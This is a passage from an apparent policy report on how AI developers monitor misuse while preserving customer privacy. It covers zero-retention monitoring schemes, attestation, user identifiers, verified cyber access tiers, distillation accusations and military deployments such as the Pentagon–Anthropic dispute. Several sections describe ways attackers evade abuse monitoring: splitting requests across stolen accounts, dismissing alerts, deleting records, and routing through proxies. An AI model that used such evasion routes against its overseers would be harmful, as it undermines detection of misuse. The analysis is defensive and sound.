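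If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the Safety Case contains the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses. The bank's security team reviews the transcripts and has seven days to report back to Anthropic. Exame notes that the bank's staff can't directly read the encrypted safety records, so they probably need its ordinary logs to find out what happened.

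Storage is cheap. At the earlier rates, all the hypothetical developer's ZDR customers together would pay about $2,250 a month to keep 30 days of requests. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, and Turow expects the extra storage fees to be "immaterial".

Staff time costs more. After a second automated check, the developer in the earlier example still had about 1,000 false flags a day, and these customers would account for about 300 of them. If security analysts earning $50 an hour spent an hour on each of those 300, the work would cost about $5.5 million a year. Under EFS, customers rather than the developer pay for that work.

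EFS also leaves some data with Anthropic. It covers requests made through the main API, but not uploaded files, code-execution containers, sessions in Anthropic's managed agent service or the results of batch jobs, which Anthropic stores for 29 days. Workspaces set up for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, can't use EFS, so it does little for hospitals that rely on that setting.

### What Anthropic receives when a flag is raised

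In November, Turow told Metz that Anthropic, as well as the customer, gets an alert about a flag, although Anthropic can't open the related data. Abdullahi similarly reports that Anthropic receives monitoring metadata but no conversation content. Anthropic's September announcement had given the impression that only the customer would hear about a flag, by saying that signals would go directly to customers and that no Anthropic employee would need to review them.

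These accounts are compatible, because Anthropic said in September that its staff would not need to read conversations but did not say that it would be unaware of the flags. Anthropic therefore learns that a case exists, and later what the customer concluded, but not what anyone wrote. How much reaches Anthropic from Bedrock, where the data flow stays inside AWS, is less clear.

Without the alert, a dishonest customer could ignore a Safety Case and Anthropic would never know. The alert lets Anthropic count a customer's cases, ask questions and suspend the account.

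Anthropic's API terms generally allow it to keep flagged sessions for up to two years, even under ZDR. But Help Net Security reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies of data they have transferred to a customer's storage under EFS. A bank's contract should state which rule applies if a real-time classifier flags a session.

### Private Safety Processing and Private Inference

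OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is similar to EFS. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's conversations. When they find one, the customer receives a full alert, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, although OpenAI is also developing an option to store it on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

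Anthropic and OpenAI differ mainly in who acts on the flag. Anthropic asks the customer to investigate and report back, while OpenAI can use its limited signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can then appeal by sharing some of its data. By November both companies offered monitoring without giving their staff access to the text, although The Next Web had described them in August as having reached opposite answers.

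OpenAI began introducing Private Safety Processing in September to a small group of companies and has not given a date for a wider launch. It also promised a technical white paper that month but does not appear to have published one. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the scanning software accesses text that OpenAI's staff cannot decrypt.

Private Inference would go further by hiding prompts and responses from OpenAI even while the model processes them. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI was running a closed alpha test of it in late November. Private Inference relies on confidential computing, in which a processor runs software in an isolated area of memory and encrypts that memory. Someone with full control of the rest of the machine would see only encrypted data.

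The customer still has to know which software is running inside. Remote attestation provides evidence of this in four steps:

1. The hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes.
2. The customer's computer sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The hardware signs the hash, the random number and an encryption key that works only with the isolated area, using a secret key tied to the chip.
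4. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of versions it accepts. It sends the prompt only if everything matches.

The signed message has this form:

quote = Sign(chip key; hash of software, random number, encryption key)

Phala, which sells such a service, describes this check in *Private Inference*. The customer's own software verifies the quote before sending any data, so the customer doesn't have to rely on Phala for the result. The encrypted connection ends inside the isolated area, so the text stays encrypted on every server along the way.

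Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is harmless. A LessWrong essay from December 2025, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, notes that users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring system. The monitoring system deserves the most attention because it has to read everything. If it can report only one of 16 categories and one of four severity levels, each alert has 64 possible values, or 6 bits (log₂ 64), which is too little to reveal a sentence. If it could add a written explanation, it could copy the whole prompt into that.

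| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing | Private Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where stored text sits | Customer's cloud account | Customer's systems; storage at OpenAI in development | Protects text during processing, not a storage system |
| Who controls the keys | Customer | Customer | Isolated hardware, during processing |
| Who runs the scan | Anthropic or the cloud company | OpenAI's automated systems | Not public |
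| What the developer receives | Alert and metadata | Category and severity | No readable prompts or responses |
| Who acts on a flag | Customer investigates and reports back | OpenAI decides on enforcement; customer can appeal | Not public |
| Status in late November 2026 | Public beta | Small group of customers | Closed alpha test |

### Where these designs can fail

If the customer is the attacker, EFS leaves the attacker to investigate itself. An attacker would report every alert as a false alarm, and honest customers would usually do the same because most alerts are false alarms, so Anthropic would learn very little from the reports. It would learn more from the alerts, because several independent alerts on the same account are stronger evidence than one, whatever the customer says. But Anthropic still couldn't tell an attacker from a security firm testing a client's systems with permission,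 because the difference might be in text that it can't read.

Both companies limit their systems to eligible customers, which should keep out a newly created shell company. An eligible customer could still delete its records or revoke the key, which would make the scans fail. The developer should treat such a failure as a warning.

Customer-held records work much better against stolen accounts, because the customer wants to catch the thief and knows what its staff normally do. The same is true if an AI agent breaks into an internal database that nobody asked it to touch. The main problem is that the customer may respond too slowly. A security team that took all seven days to respond would be far too late to stop an intruder as fast as the ShinyHunters affiliate, who took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An intruder with that much control might also be able to delete the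 records and alerts.

Neither company has explained how it would find an attack spread over several customers. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example, who split 76 requests equally between four accounts, had stolen each account from a different customer. Each customer's records would be far too weak for an alert, although the combined records would give about even odds.

If each scan produced a numerical score, the developer could combine this evidence without reading any text. It would also need a way to link the accounts, such as a shared internet address. That would mean collecting information about every customer's users, including those who never triggered an alert, which is more than the narrow signals that OpenAI and Anthropic have described.

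False alarms are also harder to correct. Under EFS, nobody at Anthropic can reread a blocked request to find the classifier's mistake, and the company can't use the text to train classifiers. It can learn from customers' reports and other traffic, but a classifier may still keep wrongly flagging one bank's unusual software. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI has not explained how it will handle false positives.

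A customer may have to give up the privacy it wanted in order to appeal. If OpenAI restricts a law firm's account because of a false alarm, the best evidence in the firm's favour may be a client's confidential documents. The firm would have to choose between sharing them and accepting the restriction. An independent reviewer with permission to see such material could help, but OpenAI's announcement does not mention one.

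Confidential computing complicates software updates. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of system, lists updates among the open problems in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, along with appeals and incidents. Developers need to change classifiers quickly when someone finds a way around them, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, and every change produces a new hash. If customers take two weeks to inspect each version, attackers have two weeks to use the flaw, but if customers accept every version automatically, a harmful update would also pass the check. A public log of all versions would at least let outsiders inspect them later and discover a harmful one.

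### Temporary zero data retention

Since 1 September, Anthropic has let eligible customers use Fable with ordinary ZDR while they wait for EFS. Anthropic limits this to customers' internal business applications, with some exceptions for products built on Claude. Its real-time classifiers still check all traffic, and it can withdraw the arrangement, for example in response to misuse.

This was a large concession, because Anthropic had called retention essential for detecting attacks that span many requests in its August risk report. About three weeks later, it waived the requirement for some of its largest customers. If all of the hypothetical developer's ZDR customers had a similar waiver for the 83 days between the announcement of EFS and its public beta, they would send about 2.5 billion requests that the developer could not search later. It would have only individual flags to act on.

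Anthropic can argue that the risk is lower because it approves these customers and restricts what they build. These controls help against a dishonest customer or an anonymous member of the public. They do much less against stolen credentials, which Anthropic gave as a reason for retaining data, because a thief can use an approved customer's key. Customers that keep and search their own logs can catch some of this misuse.

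### Services that cannot link conversations

Some services prevent the operator from linking requests. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, combines confidential computing with a relay, run by another company, that hides the user's IP address. The user's device proves that it is allowed to use the service by sending single-use tokens that don't identify it.

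The tokens rely on a blind signature, which lets a service sign a number without seeing it. In simplified form, the device chooses a number m and hides it by multiplying it by a random factor, rᵉ. The service checks the user's account and signs the result with its secret exponent d:

(m · rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ · r

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed large number, and the service chooses e and d so that raising r to the power e and then to the power d gives back r. The device divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on m. When the device later spends the token, the service can check the signature and refuse a second use, but it can't tell which account received the token.

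A service can still limit how many tokens each account gets per day, and a classifier inside the isolated hardware can block individual requests. But if someone sends 100 versions of a forbidden prompt, the service can't link them to one person or identify which account to ban. A developer that offered a model as capable as Fable in this way would have to rely on refusal training, rate limits and checks on single requests.

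## Verifying customers and their users when access is resold

Apple designed its service so that nobody can link a request to a person. Most AI developers lose that link unintentionally, because another company sold the user access.

### What each link loses

Suppose a small firm builds a programming assistant on Claude and buys access to the model through AWS. A user signs up for the assistant with an email address and a payment card.

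| Party | What it usually knows | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| End user | Who they are and what they want | Email address, payment details, prompts |
| Application builder | Each user's sign-up details and habits | Prompts, all under the builder's own account |
| Cloud reseller | The builder's name, billing details and total use | Payment, less a fee, and perhaps summaries |
| Developer | What the reseller passes on | |

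Some builders also buy through a gateway, a service that routes many applications' requests to many models, and this adds another link.

Cloud companies that resell access to Anthropic's models brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic warned investors in its share filing that customer verification varies by access channel and that this could limit its ability to keep malicious users out, NDTV Profit reports.

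Cloud companies may be reluctant to fill the gap by giving Anthropic their customers' names. They sell Anthropic's models but also compete with it, and a developer that knows who the customers are can offer to serve them directly and avoid paying the cloud company's fee. Those fees are worth protecting, since Anthropic's payments to cloud companies and other sales partners grew by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

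### One key, 50,000 users

Suppose the programming assistant has 50,000 users who each send ten requests a day, and its builder buys access directly from the hypothetical developer. All 500,000 daily requests arrive under one API key. They make up 0.5% of the developer's traffic, so the builder pays about $50 million a year. The developer's classifiers show that someone is using the assistant to write malware, but the developer can't tell the 20 users who are doing so from the other 49,980.

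If the developer bans the key, it stops all 20 but also cuts off everyone else. It loses $50 million a year in revenue and saves $20 million on inference, a net loss of $30 million. If it does nothing, the 20 carry on.

The AI company can also send the builder the times of the suspicious requests and ask it to find the users in its own logs. An honest builder has good reason to help. If each user pays $100 a month, banning 20 of them costs the builder $2,000 a month, while refusing could end its business. But the builder may not keep logs or may take weeks to reply, and some builders attract customers because they ask no questions.

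### Passing the duty on by contract

The easiest remedy is a contract that makes the customer responsible for its users, as OpenAI does with customers on zero data retention (ZDR) or Modified Abuse Monitoring. These customers must also meet any legal duties to moderate and report content. The customer is usually better placed than OpenAI to do this work, since it has the sign-up details and can keep its own logs. However, OpenAI doesn't keep these customers' prompts, so it has little means of checking whether they do it.

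Records can also be missing further down the chain. Anthropic lets the providers of certain products built on Claude offer business customers a temporary option to use Fable with zero data retention (ZDR). An investigator would then have to rely on whatever records the provider or its customer had kept, if any.

### Opaque identifiers

An identifier for each end user would solve much of the problem in the worked case. SpaceXSI lets builders attach a "safety_identifier" to every request, and describes the field as the same as OpenAI's. The builder gives each user a fixed string that means nothing to outsiders. If a request breaks the rules, SpaceXSI can trace it to that string instead of to the whole key, and the builder can look up the person. SpaceXSI asks gateways to do the same for their users.

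At the earlier false alarm rate of 0.1%, the assistant's key would get about 500 false flags a day, and a few correct ones would be hard to notice among them. If flags were counted by user identifier instead, a typical user would get one false flag every 100 days, so an identifier with five flags in an afternoon would stand out.

SpaceXSI advises builders to send a hash of an internal user ID, never a name or email address. The hash alone hides little if the IDs are the numbers 1 to 50,000, because anyone can hash all 50,000 and compare the results. A builder can prevent this by adding a secret value to the ID before hashing it.

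The identifiers are reliable only if the builder is honest. SpaceXSI doesn't check their format, so a dishonest builder, or a thief with the builder's key, could invent a new one for every request. A banned user can open another account and get a new identifier, and someone who uses two applications will have two identifiers that the developer can't connect. The system therefore works best when the builder wants to find the abusers and the developer could otherwise ban only the builder's single key.

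### Verifying the organisation

A developer can also find out who the builder is. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number, and asks individuals for a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie.

The programme also lets Anthropic identify customers who use Claude through AWS, Google or Microsoft without asking the cloud company for their names. The customer opens a free Anthropic account, then runs a command that proves it controls its cloud account. Anthropic can then connect traffic billed by the cloud company to a verified organisation. But only customers who want something from Anthropic beyond the ordinary model have a reason to do this. Others can remain known only to the cloud company that bills them.

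### Access to Mythos

Trusted access programmes require more proof from customers and give those they verify capabilities that other customers don't get. Anthropic began offering this kind of access in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. By June about 200 organisations had access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

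On 6 October, Anthropic opened applications to its Cyber Verification Program much more widely. The program now covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models in three tiers. OpenAI runs a similar program called Daybreak, which has two tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether vulnerabilities are real |
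| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 people | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 people | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber |

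Applicants need more proof for higher tiers of access. A penetration testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs a recognised credential, such as an accreditation or public credit for discovering a vulnerability. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, and it moved the Glasswing members into that tier. An independent researcher with a passport and an ordinary paid subscription can apply for Defense Access, which provides a more restricted version of a kind of model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for the public in June. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which leaves little time to check applicants' accounts of their work.

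Verification also doesn't stop a thief from using a verified customer's account, so Anthropic sets security rules. Customers with Defense Access must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they can't use API keys at all. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. Under a seven-day limit, they would have had to steal at least two more.

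Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in the programme except organisations it has already exempted for Fable or Mythos. Customers of the Google-managed version of Claude have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic, which restores some of the visibility it normally loses there. Anthropic says Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review that the programme requires, so for now Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers with an exemption. As a result, the Bedrock customers with the loosest cybersecurity checks are also exempt from data retention.

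Daybreak approval doesn't include ZDR, which customers must arrange separately with OpenAI. To use ZDR with GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest specialised model, a customer must set up Private Safety Processing and get separate approval for the model. Reduced refusals are off until an administrator turns them on, and a large contract doesn't guarantee access.

### Selling the result instead of the model

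Neither company lets a verified customer simply pass its access on. Under Daybreak, OpenAI forbids resale and any use in customer-facing products, and refers companies that want to build such products to a separate partner programme. Anthropic approves each outside service individually. A security firm can have its own staff use Claude on a client's systems and deliver a report. It can also apply to sell a product in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

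This lets the developer serve 50,000 users without verifying all of them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest danger, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards an attack. A user who can receive only a patch or an alert has much less to use in an attack.

The argument is strong for alerts about a company's own network but weaker for vulnerability scanners, because a list of a program's flaws is useful to anyone who wants to attack it. Anthropic's own scanner is for code the customer owns, so its safety depends partly on stopping people from uploading code they don't own. But anyone can download the code of open-source software, and many companies run the same programs.

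### Distillation as a test

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers (and the reasoning, if possible), and fine-tunes its own model on them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models.

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, starting in late 2024 or earlier.

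The companies allegedly exploited nearly every link in the chain. They bought access from developers, from cloud companies and from gateways that automatically hide details about the user. They also used "transfer stations", a grey market of proxies that get around the developers' bans on certain countries. Teams shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. When a developer blocked one route, software switched to another.

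The agencies suggest looking for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate, and traffic on the scale of a large company. Developers can catch careless distillers this way. But someone who needs 30 million answers in a month can spread the work over 10,000 accounts, each sending 100 requests a day, as a busy programmer might. Developers then have to find what the accounts have in common. Anthropic said in June that Alibaba had used thousands of fraudulent accounts (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). OpenAI describes a related method for its GPT-5.6 models, in which one flagged exchange can lead to a review of an account's other conversations. The agencies also want developers, cloud companies and gateways to compare their evidence, since each may have only a fraction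 of the accounts.

They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. A legitimate customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it, the same problem that led to protests over Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* reports that a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry is right that distillation is common, and it isn't in itself illegal. But defending the technique doesn't answer the agencies, who had already called it legitimate and were objecting to how the companies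 got access.

The advisory gets at least one date wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model at the end of September 2025. The error is a good reason to ask for the evidence behind the other allegations, though it doesn't refute them.

If the allegations are broadly true, they show that customer verification is still weak. A developer has a stronger financial reason to keep out a rival that is copying its product than to catch most other misuse. Yet the agencies date some of the activity to mid-2026, more than a year after it began. Moonshot allegedly took a significant amount of data even from Fable 5, which came with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. The harm may also continue after a developer cuts off access, because it can't ban the users of someone else's copy. Axios' *U.S. accuses China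 of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a White House warning in April that distillation can strip out a model's guardrails.

### Who pays for verification

Verifying customers could cost a developer far more in lost business than in the checks themselves. Suppose the hypothetical developer has 300,000 business customers and pays $10 to verify each of them, or $3 million in total. If the paperwork drives away customers who bring in 1% of revenue, the developer loses another $60 million a year. It therefore has a reason to verify only the customers who ask for dangerous capabilities, which is roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI do.

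Small customers find the requirements hardest to meet. OpenAI says individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key to use Daybreak. A small testing firm without a recognised credential can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but it must have existed for at least a year and employ two certified testers. This excludes a firm that two talented people started last month, though a bank's established team would probably qualify.

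Some customers are barred because of who owns them, whatever paperwork they produce. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran to any business more than 50% owned by companies from such countries, wherever it operates. An executive put the cost in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*. This is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for a safeguard. But the rule also excludes harmless subsidiaries, and if the agencies are right, determined companies got access through proxies.

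Selective access also gives developers power over who can defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos. Governments can gain some of this power too. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request and told the government who they were. OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure because doing so would keep the best tools from other defenders, including those abroad.

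An applicant also gives up privacy. A researcher who once needed only an email address may now have to provide a passport and a photograph of their face, which a thief could do more with than an opaque identifier. Anthropic can also refuse applicants for reasons other than identity. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers whether local law could force an organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because these firms are more likely to pass the capabilities on or put them to another use.

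## Supplying models to governments and to systems the customer runs

Anthropic is wary of giving special access to firms that mainly serve armies and intelligence agencies. Yet it has supplied such agencies in the United States since 2024, and it can see almost nothing of how they use its models. The weights stay secret in these deployments, but the customer or a contractor controls the computers that hold them, so the developer still loses most of its powers.

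### Four places to run a model

A classified cloud is a group of data centres that handles state secrets on networks separate from the public internet. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through partner companies' platforms since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an account of this arrangement that the government did not rebut. Anthropic can't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything. Anthropic can't patch the model like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, which the cloud company and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it.

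An air-gapped data centre has no outside connection, so someone has to carry a new model in on a drive. The customer's staff then decide whether to install it. The developer can ask them to delete the old model but can't check that they did.

If a bank runs a model on its own servers but leaves them connected to the developer, the developer can count requests, send new classifiers and withhold a licence renewal, as far as the contract allows. The bank can end all of this by disconnecting the servers.

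Phones can hold only small models. A model with three billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 1.5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone, while one with a trillion weights would need 500 gigabytes. The maker can replace or remove the model through a software update, but only when the phone is online, and sometimes only if the owner agrees. A skilled owner may be able to copy the weights, but a model this small can do less harm than a large one.

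| Where the model runs | Seeing use | Knowing the user | Intervening during use | Repairing or withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified cloud (Claude Gov) | No | The agency, not the analyst | No | Can offer a new model; the customer decides |
| Air-gapped data centre | No | The organisation | Only through checks supplied with the model | Can deliver new files; the customer decides |
| Customer's connected servers | What the contract allows | The organisation | Through supplied checks, which it can update | Yes, while the connection lasts |
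| Phone | Usually not | Perhaps an account | Through supplied checks | Through software updates |

Refusal training works in all four places.

Google has sold its Gemini models for air-gapped use since August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). SC Media names Singapore's government technology agency and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early customers. For American defence customers, Google's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists a small model, Gemini Flash-8B, along with audit logging, monitoring and alerts. A Google white paper also describes audit trails that nobody can alter and threat detection based on Mandiant's work.

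These tools mainly help the customer's security team, which could use them to see that one employee called Gemini 4,000 times overnight. But an audit trail doesn't identify dangerous prompts, and it stays with the customer.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets by itself. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law.

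On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions or declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. The California court later pointed out that using the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while the label would treat it as a danger to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk.

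The two sides were fighting over a clause that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

A contract can still make distinctions that software can't. Whether a search of phone records amounts to mass surveillance of Americans depends on whose records they are, who authorised the search and what else the agency has collected, and a prompt may contain none of that information. A technical limit works even when the customer lies, but it is less precise. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

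Contracts are limited as a safeguard because the developer has to learn about a breach before it can object. Anthropic seems to get this information from people. One of the Pentagon's complaints was that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei then told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

A government can also punish a supplier that insists on its own terms. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the sanctions could have cut the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, according to evidence the government didn't rebut. The dispute also brought in some business. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* describes a surge in public use of Claude, along with new caution among contractors.

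### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so two courts heard the challenges. In California, the government first argued that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during an operation. An official made that claim in a declaration on 17 March and left it out of his next one, a week later. The government then argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. On 27 August the court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

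The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but they held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive.

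The majority relied partly on Anthropic's own statement that it builds restrictions into Claude. Training a model to refuse certain requests is the main safeguard that still works once the model is inside a classified network, and the ruling lets the Pentagon treat that training as a reason to exclude the supplier. Any developer that wants defence contracts now has a reason to train fewer refusals into its military models, or to agree on each one in advance.

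Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending. Morse thought the court would probably grant it, because since 2018 the court had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the ruling doesn't stop other agencies from using Claude.

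The Pentagon's order of 5 March banning the model allowed 180 days to remove it. On 11 September officials still expected to need until October to move the last classified work elsewhere, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The litigation may explain some of the delay. But removal took about seven months even though the customer itself wanted the model gone, while AWS withdrew Fable 5 from Bedrock on the day Anthropic asked it to.

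### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon on the day Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs the safety layer, including classifiers it can update. OpenAI does not put models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as drones. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are to stay involved, and OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks it.

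If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI has much more power to see how its models are used and to intervene than Anthropic had. The Pentagon's position is therefore hard to follow, because it excluded Anthropic partly for fear of interference but accepted OpenAI, which advertises its ability to change the safety checks on a running system. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic did not.

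The contract's limits are looser than OpenAI's summary of them. OpenAI lists directing autonomous weapons among its red lines, but the published clause forbids this only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says later changes in law or policy won't loosen the terms, but the only date in the published wording on weapons is that of a January 2023 directive, so much would depend on how a court read the rest. On 2 March, the two sides tightened the wording on surveillance by adding a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement.

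OpenAI argues that a model in the cloud can't power a fully autonomous weapon. This is reasonable for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less convincing for a targeting system, which can run in a data centre, select a target there and send only the coordinates to the missile.

OpenAI's account does not explain who reads the classifiers' warnings, or whether the Pentagon can overrule a block during an operation. In an internal memo quoted in the California ruling, Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater". He runs a competitor that had just lost the Pentagon's business, which may have influenced his view, but outsiders can't check OpenAI's description.

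### Maven and the Minab school strike

On 28 February, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. Amnesty International counted more than 150 dead, including at least 120 children. Several investigations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). The Pentagon had not publicly accepted responsibility by June, but The Next Web notes that the Washington Post took Hegseth's March promise of a "thorough probe" as a tacit acknowledgement that the US was responsible.

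US Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the software company Palantir. The Next Web reports that Maven used Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them and match weapons to them. EuroZprávy.cz's *Pentagon trucuje. Nedostal plný přístup k AI od Anthropicu, tak se pomstil*, drawing on the BBC, describes a larger role for analysts, who gathered satellite and drone images in Maven, then used Claude to help identify possible targets and write briefings for commanders. Neither account establishes that Claude had anything to do with the school.

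Amodei told Bloomberg in June that Anthropic didn't know exactly how the military had used its models, but that a human makes the final decision and he thought this principle "was obeyed here". As The Next Web points out, he can't know whether the principle was obeyed without knowing how the models were used. It is believable that he doesn't know, since the court record shows that Anthropic can't view the Pentagon's prompts.

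American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and critics doubt that human approval meant much at that pace. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created the original Project Maven, warned that making more decisions is not the same as making the right ones. The rate alone doesn't prove that the checks were hurried. If 20 reviewers had been on duty around the clock, each target could have had nearly 29 minutes of one person's time, and planners may have approved many targets before the war. The Pentagon's records could show how long reviewers took, but Anthropic doesn't have them.

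### Who should do the overseeing

One reason to keep developers out is secrecy, since a prompt about a planned raid could get soldiers killed if it leaked from a company's servers. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* also makes a democratic argument, that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter a vital tool is a risk even if it means no harm. Amodei has himself said that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions.

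Other countries have a further reason to want their own copies. A foreign ministry running Fable 5 on its own isolated servers would not have lost it overnight when the US issued its export control order in June. But the developer also could not have withdrawn a dangerous model from that ministry.

The argument for state control is strongest when the question is whether an operation is justified. It is weaker when the question is whether a model is reliable enough for the job, because the developer usually knows more about how the model fails, and the developer can't learn from failures it never sees. State oversight is least reassuring when the state itself may be misusing the model. An agency that unlawfully spied on the country's own citizens would hold the only logs, and courts or legislators could not act until they found out about the spying.

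### What a developer can still require

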